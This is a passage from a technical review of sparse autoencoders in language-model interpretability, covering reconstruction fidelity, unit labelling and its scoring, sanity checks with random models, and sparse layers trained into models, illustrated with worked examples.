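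Many units in such large dictionaries never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves about 12 million live units out of 34 million. A dead unit gets no training signal from the ordinary loss, because changing its weights slightly doesn't change the output. Gao and colleagues therefore added a second loss that trains dead units to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Together with the matched starting weights, this kept dead units to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4.

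Researchers now usually train a separate SAE for each layer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven language models with TopK SAEs. Each SAE has between 32,000 and 128,000 units, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. Separate dictionaries can specialise, but they make it harder to follow a word through the model. Yun and colleagues could compare unit 30 at layers 0 and 4 directly because the layers shared one dictionary. With separate SAEs, researchers first have to find the matching unit at each layer.

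SAEs also find units tied to particular words and symbols, so part of a dictionary can resemble a lookup table for tokens. In small Pythia models, Cunningham and colleagues found units that fire only on "the", on full stops or on apostrophes. Units that fire on a single symbol can still carry information about its context. There were several apostrophe units, including one for apostrophes in words like "don't" and another for those in phrases like "I'll".

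### Splicing and fidelity

Researchers need to know how much of the hidden state the SAE captures before they use its units to explain a model. They usually report the number of active units and two measures of fidelity.

Normalised reconstruction error is the average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean hidden state. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than guessing the mean. Many papers instead report the share of variance explained, which is one minus this number. It was at least 65% for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. Papers have to report L0, the average number of active units, with either figure because more active units generally make reconstruction easier.

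The other measure, added cross-entropy loss, is the average rise in the model's loss over many tokens when researchers splice in the SAE's reconstruction. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the hidden state with the reconstruction, and run the remaining layers as usual. The cross-entropy loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If splicing halves that probability, the loss rises by ln 2, or about 0.69.

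A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a low added loss. Suppose a hidden state has two independent entries. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the next word is "he" or "she", the only two possible words. The first entry then accounts for 100/101 of the variance. Suppose also that the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she" is six times the second entry.

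Squared error weights all directions equally, but later layers depend on some directions more than others. An SAE that copies the first entry and sets the second to zero explains 99% of the variance, but it makes the two logits equal. The probability of the correct word drops from 99.8% to 50%, which adds about 0.69 to the loss. Another SAE might halve the first entry and copy the second exactly. It explains only 75% of the variance, but the probabilities of "he" and "she" don't change, so the added loss is zero.

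In practice, reconstruction error and added loss often rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relation between them when they held L0 fixed and changed only the size of the dictionary. But the relation depends on how the SAE was trained. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs added less loss than SAEs with other activation functions.

Added loss is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Some researchers compare it with the loss added by replacing the hidden state with zeros. If zeros raise the loss by 10 and the SAE raises it by 0.2, the SAE has recovered 98% of the loss. But setting the whole hidden state to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% as much computation.

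Even perfect fidelity wouldn't make the units meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible hidden state its own unit. It would have an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error, but it would reveal nothing about structure. Splicing also replaces the whole hidden state at once, so a good result doesn't show that any particular unit has the right label or that the model relies on it.

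### Are hidden states sparse at all?

An SAE produces a sparse code for any vectors, including random ones. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) asked whether such codes fit language model activations better than they fit data with no sparse structure.

They found that L0 was an unreliable measure, because a tiny coefficient counts as much as a large one. Instead, they took the sparse coding loss and divided it by λ times the average size of the largest coefficient:

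(‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁) / (λ max α)

This score equals the number of active units when the reconstruction is perfect and all non-zero coefficients are equal. Coefficients of 2, 2 and 0.01 would give 2.005, whereas L0 would be 3. Any reconstruction error raises the score, so a code can't get a low score just by leaving most of the vector unreconstructed.

Deng and colleagues first tested the measure on artificial data with a known number of active features. Its scores were close to the true number up to about 20, then levelled off. It also clearly separated three datasets with sparse structure from three without. They then applied it to the embedding tables of small BERT models, of models trained on simple children's stories, and of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. All the tables scored much lower than random Gaussian vectors, which means sparse codes fitted them better.

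They also examined every layer of four BERT models on Wikipedia abstracts. All the layers were sparse by this measure. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest, and the codes became denser with depth, then sparser again near the end. This is plausible if a token's representation initially contains little more than the token's identity, then includes more information from the context, and is finally reduced to what is needed for the prediction.

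The study partly supports the assumption behind SAEs. Beating random vectors shows that the embeddings have some structure that a sparse code can exploit, but it doesn't show that the model uses the units found. The measure may also become less reliable when there are far more features than dimensions, because sparse data then starts to look Gaussian. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models do have far more features than dimensions.

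Results from larger models suggest that sparse codes miss part of a model's activations. When Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs, the fit was much better with a term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 active units per token, this term is about 0.20, so if the formula holds for larger dictionaries, even an unlimited number of units would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remainder could be unstructured noise or structure that sparse codes don't capture.

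### Fidelity across layers and components in Qwen3

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on three chat models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. For the two smaller models, they trained SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs as well as the hidden states, so readers can compare fidelity between components.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
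|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors encoded | Hidden states, attention outputs, MLP outputs | Hidden states, attention outputs, MLP outputs | Hidden states |
| Layers | All | All | 0–8 |
| Units per SAE | 16,000 or 65,000 | 16,000 | 65,000 |
| Target L0 | 80 or 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Training tokens | 5 billion | 7 billion | 9 billion |

In Qwen3-1.7B, the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance almost everywhere, but their effect on predictions varied much more. With SAEs for hidden states or MLP outputs, the model kept most of its performance in the first two layers, did much worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually recovered from layer 5 to layer 27. He and colleagues suggest that the early layers hold simple local information and that layers 2 to 4 mix it in ways that are harder to separate, but did not test this.

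Raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained, but it generally improved predictions. The extra active units apparently captured directions that are small but important to the later layers, like the second entry in the "he" and "she" example. A larger dictionary didn't always help. For attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 units preserved performance less consistently than those with 16,000, and at layer 2 they also explained unusually little variance.

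The mismatch between explained variance and preserved predictions was clearest in Qwen3-4B. SAEs for attention outputs explained a large share of the variance but preserved the model's predictions worst. SAEs for MLP outputs in the middle layers explained notably less variance but preserved predictions better. Choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction error alone would therefore mean picking the ones that damage predictions more.

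The comparison between components needs some caution. He and colleagues call their measure "delta LM loss" but describe it as the extent to which the model's performance can be recovered. If they measured recovery relative to deleting the component, attention could score badly because deleting one layer's attention output does little harm, so even a small added loss would be a large share of the loss from deletion.

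He and colleagues also tested whether a single unit could make the models refuse requests. They looked for units active on several tokens of a refusal, chose the most effective one, and added its direction to the hidden states while the model wrote its answer. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, Qwen3-4B's refusals of unsafe requests rose from 68.5% to 95%. Its refusals of safe requests also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%, so the unit made the model more likely to refuse in general rather than better at recognising danger. When they added a randomly chosen unit's direction instead, refusals of unsafe requests fell to 2.3%.

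These results show that the direction can change the model's behaviour, but the scoring makes it unclear what the unit represents. He and colleagues counted any answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A unit that only promoted those words could score almost as well as one that represented the decision to refuse. They did limit the search to the first 80% of the layers, to avoid directions that act only on the output words.

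## How a unit gets a label and how the label is scored

Training gives each unit a direction and a rule for when it fires, and researchers label the unit afterwards. They read the texts on which it fires most strongly, list the tokens that its direction promotes, or have a language model write a description. These methods can produce different labels for the same unit because they describe different things about it.

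### What a unit detects and what it promotes

Most labels come from top activations. A researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records the unit's value on every token, and looks for what the passages with the highest values have in common. Yun and colleagues labelled their units for "left" and "light" this way. Such a label describes when the unit fires but not its effect on the model's output.

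The logit lens fills part of this gap without using any text. Let v be the unit's direction and uₜ the row of the output matrix for token t. Adding the unit to the last hidden state with coefficient a changes the logit of t by

a (uₜ · v)

if one leaves out the rescaling that most models apply just before the output matrix. The unit promotes the tokens with the largest dot products and suppresses those with the most negative ones. Researchers use the same calculation at earlier layers, where it shows only the unit's direct effect and ignores whatever later layers do with it.

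Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, pair this list with one for the input side. They multiply the unit's encoder weights by each row of the embedding table, which shows the tokens whose embeddings would switch the unit on. A model with two-entry vectors is enough to show how the lists can differ:

| Token | Embedding row | Output row |
|---|---|---|
| "social" | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
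| "security" | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

Suppose a unit's encoder weights and direction are both (0, 1). The encoder weights have a dot product of 2 with the embedding of "social", and the direction has a dot product of 2 with the output row of "security". The unit detects "social" and promotes "security", so both labels are correct. If the model used the same matrix for embeddings and outputs, the two lists would be the same.

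Google's Gemma 2 models use one matrix for both embedding input tokens and scoring output tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B has two. Liu and Deng measured how many units in these models have a coherent list of tokens. To pass, a unit's top ten tokens had to be spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and its effect had to be concentrated on a few tokens. In both Gemma models they tested, about a quarter of the units passed for promoted tokens, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama, almost none passed in the early layers, but over half did in the last. For detected tokens, Llama's pass rate was high in the early layers and close to zero after the first third of the model. The logit lens would therefore usually give an early Llama unit a meaningless list, even if the unit reliably detects a particular word.

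The pass rates depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, although the trend across layers changed little when they varied those thresholds. The words in a coherent list can be related by meaning or by spelling. At layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, one unit promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", another promotes "your" in several languages, and a third promotes "Ex", "EX" and "exh".

To check the promoted lists, Liu and Deng removed units at the positions where they fired most strongly. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, this changed the logit of the associated token more than removing a comparison unit of similar size. The check doesn't apply to the lists of detected tokens, since removing a unit's output can't show what switched it on. Some units may also have a role that neither list captures. For example, a unit can change which positions the next attention block reads from without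 promoting any recognisable token.

### Why the strongest activations can mislead

The top passages for a unit may be a small and unusual sample of its activations. Suppose a unit fires on 10,000 tokens in a corpus. The word is "bank" on 500 of them, with an average activation of 10. The other 9,500 are assorted words with an average activation of 1. The top 20 passages will probably all contain "bank", and a researcher will label the unit as one for "bank". But 95% of its activations are on other words, which account for about two thirds of its total activation.

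Weak activations are more likely to be false positives, in which a hidden state only partly overlaps with the unit's encoder weights. A threshold removes many of these, but not all.

Other weak activations belong to a wider category that the top passages don't reveal. If a unit tracks words for institutions that hold money, "bank" might be the strongest case and "lender" a weaker one. To distinguish this unit from one that fires on "bank" and on noise, a researcher has to sample passages from the whole range of activation values, not just the top.

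### Scoring a description automatically

A dictionary may have millions of units, far too many to label by hand. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced a procedure in which language models label neurons and score the labels. Others soon applied it to SAE units. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect passages on which the unit fires strongly, with its value on each token.
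2. Show some of these passages to a language model and ask it for a short description of what activates the unit.
3. Give the description to another language model, the simulator, which predicts the unit's value on every token of passages held back from the second step.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true values. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

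For example, GPT-4 described one unit in the small model Pythia-70M as the dollar sign. But in the passage "for just £5.99 €6.99 $9.99", the unit's value was 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€", 4.9 on "$" and zero on the other 11 tokens. A simulator that predicted a high value only on "$" would have a correlation of 0.55 on this passage. With the description "currency symbols", a simulator that predicted the same high value on all three symbols would have a correlation of 0.98. The score can therefore show that a description is too narrow if the held-out passages include cases the description misses.

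*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description, that GPT-4 wrote a poor one, or that the simulator misapplied the description. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so it is hard to know whether a high score reflects a good description or the simulator's skill at spotting patterns.

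Predicting a value for every token takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now ask a model for yes-or-no judgements. In detection, the model is given the label and a passage, and predicts whether the passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the unit activates on those tokens. Fuzzing is the better test of a word-level label, because a model can pass the detection test by recognising only the topic.

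### An early comparison with neurons

In 2023, researchers used the simulation method to compare sparse units from Pythia-70M with neurons, random directions, the directions of greatest variance, and directions chosen to be statistically independent. In an MLP block, the sparse units had the highest average score. Part of their advantage might have come from the threshold that sets weak activations to zero, so the researchers also applied a threshold to the neurons and random directions, whose scores did not noticeably change.

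For hidden states, the sparse units beat every alternative on both strongly activating and random passages when the researchers scored the two kinds separately. When they scored them together, the sparse units seemed no better than individual coordinates. The combined score was misleading because some coordinates stay high throughout certain passages, such as those made up mostly of numbers.

A small example shows why this raises the correlation. Suppose a unit has the values 8, 10, 8 and 10 in one passage and zero on all four tokens of another. A simulator that predicts 9 throughout the first passage and zero throughout the second has a correlation of 0.99. Its predictions distinguish the two kinds of passage, but they don't separate the tokens with a value of 8 from those with a value of 10, which is the sort of distinction a label for a word has to make.

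These results came from a very small model and 40 to 150 units per method, so they are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with neurons also remains unsettled. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a conclusion less favourable to sparse autoencoders, as its title states. "Key-value memories" is another name for the neurons of MLP blocks and the directions they write.

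### Units that fire on a large share of tokens

Labelling is especially hard for units that fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies units active on more than 10% of tokens, which it calls dense, mainly in JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Dense units seem to reflect something present in the hidden states on a large share of tokens, rather than an accident of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25, removed from the hidden states all the directions that its dense units span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense units. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary units, dense units appeared again.

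Dense units also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This makes sense because a unit's coefficient can't be negative, so the SAE needs two units to represent a quantity that can point either way along a line. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense units they could explain into six groups:

| Group | What the units follow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
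| Meaningful words | Nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance) for many units in early layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, share a first letter |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is active in the current text | Amplifying a unit shifts the model's continuation towards that topic |
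| Nullspace | Directions that the output matrix almost ignores | A large part of the encoder weights lies in those directions |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance in the hidden states | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The alphabet units show why the source of a label matters. One unit at layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens in its logit-lens list begin with R. Top activations would be a poor guide to this unit because the passages that activate it most might have no word, letter or topic in common. The letter belongs to a token the model has yet to produce. At this layer, 21 of the dense units were alphabet units, about a fifth of the total.

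The logit lens is misleading for nullspace units. It typically lists obscure tokens that were rare in training, but when Sun and colleagues removed some of these units, the model's predictions became noticeably more or less spread out over the vocabulary. The effect of one pair shrank substantially when they held fixed the rescaling before the output matrix, so the pair apparently works through that rescaling, which the simple logit-lens formula leaves out.

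Context-binding units may have no fixed label. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified each unit and asked a language model to judge which unit's example passages best matched the text that Gemma wrote. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the units represent some general property that is hard to put into words.

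The six groups cover less than half of the dense units. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, so the paper's evidence doesn't support its title for dense units in general.

### Labels for models that have learned nothing

If label scores measure what a model has learned, they should be low for a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active units per token on the hidden states of trained and randomised versions of each model. They then sampled 100 units from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions and judge them by fuzzing.

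| Version of the model | Trained layers | Same starting vector for every occurrence of a token | Fuzzing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | Yes | Well above chance |
| Weights from before training | No | Yes | Often similar to the trained model |
| All weights replaced by random ones | No | Yes | Often similar to the trained model |
| Random weights, but trained embeddings and output matrix | No | Yes | Often similar to the trained model |
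| Trained, but with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding | Yes | No | Near chance |

The scores depend much more on whether a token always starts with the same vector than on whether the layers have learned anything. A model with random weights has learned nothing about words, but it still gives "papers" the same starting vector every time. Its layers transform that vector without erasing the difference between "papers" and other tokens, so an SAE can find a unit for that token.

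A linear layer can preserve the sparse structure of its input. If a hidden state has the sparse code x = Φα, multiplying it by any matrix M gives Mx = (MΦ)α, which changes the dictionary but not the code α. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found that GloVe vectors became easier to code sparsely after passing through a small random network. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure from their input or add some of their own.

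One unit from an untrained Pythia-6.9B shows how a label can suggest knowledge that the model doesn't have. Its top three passages were about trainers at a tennis club, "task trainers" for medical simulation, and running shoes. The description began with people who train others, which suggests that the unit represents a meaning, but the passages share only the word "trainers".

To measure how closely units are tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

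H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a unit's activation that falls on token t in its top passages. A unit that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one divided equally among four has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.4. In trained models, entropy rose with depth. It tended to be lower in the randomised models and didn't rise in the same way. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, units spread over many tokens generally had poor label scores. The trained model also had units with high entropy and high scores, meaning that one description correctly covered many different tokens. These units are better evidence of learned structure than a high average score.

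Other researchers found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues' label scores separated the two in a one-layer model. SAEs also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues themselves found a wider gap in Pythia-70M than in the largest model. They claim that average label scores often fail to show what extra an SAE learns from a trained model, not that it learns nothing extra.

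### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. It compared ordinary SAEs with three variants. In the frozen-decoder version, the unit directions stay random and only the encoder learns. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random while the thresholds and directions learn.

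Here are the results for one type of SAE, with 73,728 units and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a classifier using one unit | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

The classifiers had to recognise concepts such as a text's language or sentiment, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The editing score is the average of how well an edit changes one fact about a word and how well it preserves other facts about it, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5.

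Korznikov and colleagues scored labels for 200 units sampled from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each unit from up to 15 of its top-activating passages. Another copy of the model then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the unit. Fifty did, at varying strengths, and the other 50 were random passages that did not. The judgments were correct 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 87% or 88% of the time for the soft-frozen one (the abstract and the results section give different figures). With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of units scored above 70%.

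The low scores with a frozen encoder matter because a label describes when a unit fires, and the encoder determines that. When Korznikov and colleagues randomised the encoder, most labels became poor. In the soft-frozen SAE, the encoder was free to learn, so it is less surprising that the labels remained accurate.

The soft-frozen restriction also leaves units considerable room to learn. Let r be a unit's random starting direction and f a real feature's direction perpendicular to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B's hidden states, which have 2,304 entries. Soft-frozen units can't match a feature exactly unless they start near it, but they can align with it far more closely than a random direction typically would. Tightening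 the restriction to 0.95 lowers the possible similarity to about 0.3. The classifier's accuracy then fell only from 66% to 64%, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so these two measures do tolerate directions that are mostly random.

Fully trained SAEs still did better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 classification comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, across two model families and several types of SAE, with three training runs each. The paper's headline figures make the gap look smaller because they use the best restricted version for each measure.

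Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. If hidden states behave similarly, an SAE could reconstruct them fairly well and still lack accurate units for rare words and senses. But the artificial features occurred independently, unlike words, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to real hidden states. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

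### What a high label score proves

A high score means that a judge given the description can usually distinguish passages that activate the unit from the other passages in the test. How much this reveals about a word depends on what those other passages contain.

Heap and colleagues' randomised models included a unit whose top three passages all had "small" as the active token. Llama described it as responding to adjectives of size. Suppose the unit fires only on "small", and a judge tests the description on 50 passages with that word and 50 random ones. If five of the random passages contain words such as "large", the judge wrongly predicts that the unit fires on those five and gets the rest right. The description then scores 95% accuracy, even though the unit responds to one word and not to size adjectives in general.

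Testing on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the unit makes the error look smaller than it would be in ordinary text. If the unit fires in 1% of ordinary passages and the judge wrongly marks 10% of the rest as fitting the description, only about one in eleven of the passages it marks will activate the unit.

A better test would use passages chosen to prove the description wrong. For "small", these would contain "large" or "tiny" but not "small". For "trainers", some would use the word for coaches and others for running shoes, since a unit for people who train others should not activate on the shoes. Passing this test would be good evidence that the unit tracks a meaning, but finding out whether the model uses the unit would still require an intervention.

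## Sparse layers trained as part of the model

An SAE added to a trained model only approximates the hidden state. In normal use, the later layers receive the original vector, so they may use information from directions the SAE didn't find.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a small language model whose true units they knew. On each token, eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block are active, so the block's output is a weighted sum of eight vectors from a fixed list, which is the structure an SAE assumes. They trained a TopK SAE on one block's outputs with the right number of units and the right L0. It explained 96% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between each of the model's vectors and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for the closest of 8,192 random directions. A transcoder, which has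 the same form as an SAE but predicts the block's output from its input, reached 0.709.

The alternative is to build the sparse layer into the model and train them together. If the next component receives only Φα, it can't respond to anything missing from the code α. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an SAE added after training has no unit for a concept, either the SAE missed the concept or the model never represented it separately. Building the sparse layer into the model removes this ambiguity.

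### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted sparse layers into already trained models, then trained each whole model further so that it could adapt. For each token, the layer compares the incoming vector with every unit's vector by cosine similarity. It picks the k most similar units and outputs the unweighted sum of their vectors, so each unit is either on or off.

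For example, if three units have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the incoming vector is (1.5, 2), the similarities are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With k at 1 the layer outputs (0.6, 0.8), and with k at 2 it outputs (0.6, 1.8). The incoming vector (3, 4) gives the same outputs, because cosine similarity ignores length. The layer discards information, but it also prevents weak activations from carrying anything that someone who reads only the strongest ones would miss.

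The training loss is the usual prediction loss plus the squared distance between the layer's input and output. The second term stops the unit vectors from growing without limit. When Tamkin and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the units to reconstruct its vectors, the model performed significantly worse. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the model adapting to its sparse layers.

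They placed these layers either on the output of each attention head or on the output of each MLP block. The results below are for models trained further on Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Sparse layers | Prediction loss | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | None | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410 million parameters | Attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410 million parameters | Attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
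| 410 million parameters | MLP blocks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 160 million parameters | None | 2.72 | 46.8% |

With eight active units per attention head, the larger model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. The same setting reduced performance less in a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, raising its loss from 1.57 to 1.66.

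The clearest evidence that a model uses these units comes from an artificial task. Tamkin and colleagues generated strings of digits by moving at random between 100 numbered states, each with ten possible successors, and trained a four-layer model to continue them. With k at 1, they found units that identified particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. When they replaced the active units in the MLP blocks with units for another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. But the model with k at 1 made valid moves only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the original model.

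For ordinary text, the researchers compared units and neurons on simple patterns such as years beginning with 2. The units' average precision was more than 30% higher. The comparison favours the units, because the researchers first selected units that looked interpretable and then wrote patterns to match them. They didn't apply automated scoring to a random sample.

They also steered what the models wrote, using units that seemed to follow a topic. In the Wikipedia model, 7.5% of generated texts mentioned football. This rose to 47.5% when they switched on 18 football units, and to 95% when football units replaced all the other active units in eight attention heads. In the story model, switching on eight dragon units raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%. As a group, the units clearly affect the output, but the experiment doesn't show what any one of them does.

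### A layer that takes sparse coding steps

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, replaced the MLP block with a short sparse coding calculation. Let x be a token's vector after the attention block and D the layer's dictionary. The layer starts with α = 0, applies the update

α ← max(0, α + ηDᵀ(x − Dα) − ηλ)

twice, and passes on Dα. Here η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This is the basic update for finding a code by repeated steps, but the model learns D by predicting text, not by reconstructing vectors someone has saved. The vector x goes no further, so the rest of the model depends entirely on the code. Bai and Ma call the architecture CRATE.

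CRATE takes only two steps, whereas the full calculation in the three-unit example took about 120 to reduce the code for (1.5, 2) to a single active unit. With equivalent settings, CRATE would stop at (0.69, 0.945, 1.21), with all three units still active. Training can find a dictionary for which two steps work better, but the update alone doesn't ensure a very sparse code, and CRATE doesn't fix the number of active units (L0).

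Bai and Ma trained CRATE models with 1 to 12 layers and 6.5 to 81 million parameters. Each layer had four times as many units as the hidden state had entries. The models predicted text somewhat less well than GPT-2 models of the same depth and width, but they also had fewer parameters (81 million against 124 million at 12 layers).

According to the paper's abstract, CRATE improves interpretability by "up to 103%". Bai and Ma measured interpretability with OpenAI's simulation method, and the scores are average correlations, apparently multiplied by 100. They used three versions of the test. One uses the passages that activate each unit most strongly and some random ones, another uses only random passages, and the third, which Anthropic designed, uses shorter passages.

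| Layers | Strongest and random: CRATE / GPT-2 | Random only: CRATE / GPT-2 | Short passages: CRATE / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

The 103% gain is on random passages at six layers, where the score rises from 3.14 to 6.36. It is neither the largest gain in the table nor a typical one. At three layers, the gain on the same test is about 515%. At 12 layers, CRATE leads by 7% on the first test and 3% on the third, and with one layer GPT-2 scores higher on all three. The percentages are large mainly because the scores are so low. If the scores are multiplied by 100, as they seem to be, the six-layer rise is from 0.03 to 0.06, and the descriptions still barely predict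 when a unit fires.

Adding an SAE to GPT-2 raised its units' readability score on short passages by 38.1 points. Bai and Ma also added an SAE to CRATE, which gained 34.8 points, and they take the smaller gain as a sign that CRATE's own representations were better to begin with. But that gain is far larger than the gap between CRATE and GPT-2, so on this test an added SAE improved readability much more than CRATE's built-in layer did. On the test that includes the strongest passages, the SAE lowered CRATE's score by 10.2 points and raised GPT-2's by 6.5, so the ranking depends on the test.

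Bai and Ma switched on individual units and listed the tokens whose probabilities rose most. They show examples in which these tokens fit the units' descriptions, but don't report how often this happens.

### Keeping only the largest activations

Takahashi and colleagues changed an ordinary Llama-style model so that most layers keep only the 64 largest entries of the hidden state. Entry i becomes

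yᵢ = f(xᵢ) if xᵢ is among the k largest entries of x, and 0 otherwise

where f is a simple function such as ReLU. Making the model sparse from the start hurt training, so the researchers introduced the rule gradually. During the first fifth of training, they multiplied the smaller entries by a factor that fell steadily from 1 to 0. They left the last two layers dense.

The units here are the coordinates of the hidden state. These are arbitrary in an ordinary model but not in a TopK model, because rotating them there would change which entries are largest. Each coordinate also keeps its identity from layer to layer and throughout training. Takahashi and colleagues followed coordinate 894, which responds to the token "work". It responded only in the lower layers during the first thousand training steps, but later in nearly all layers.

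The cost is considerable. These are the results for 24-layer models trained on about 20 billion tokens:

| Width and type | Validation perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024, dense | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| 1,024, TopK | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 33.3% |
| 2,048, dense | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048, TopK | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 35.1% |

Perplexity is e raised to the prediction loss, so the sparse layers add 0.24 to the loss at the smaller width and 0.22 at the larger. A dense model of width 2,048 with only 8 layers had a perplexity of 11.22, which is better than that of the 24-layer TopK model. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with mostly four options each, fell by about 26 and 31 points, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in task accuracy as "just a few points". In an 8-layer model of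 width 1,024, making the sparsity stricter by reducing k from 64 to 8 raised perplexity from 16.13 to 18.75, and it rose to 19.40 when the last two layers were sparse as well.

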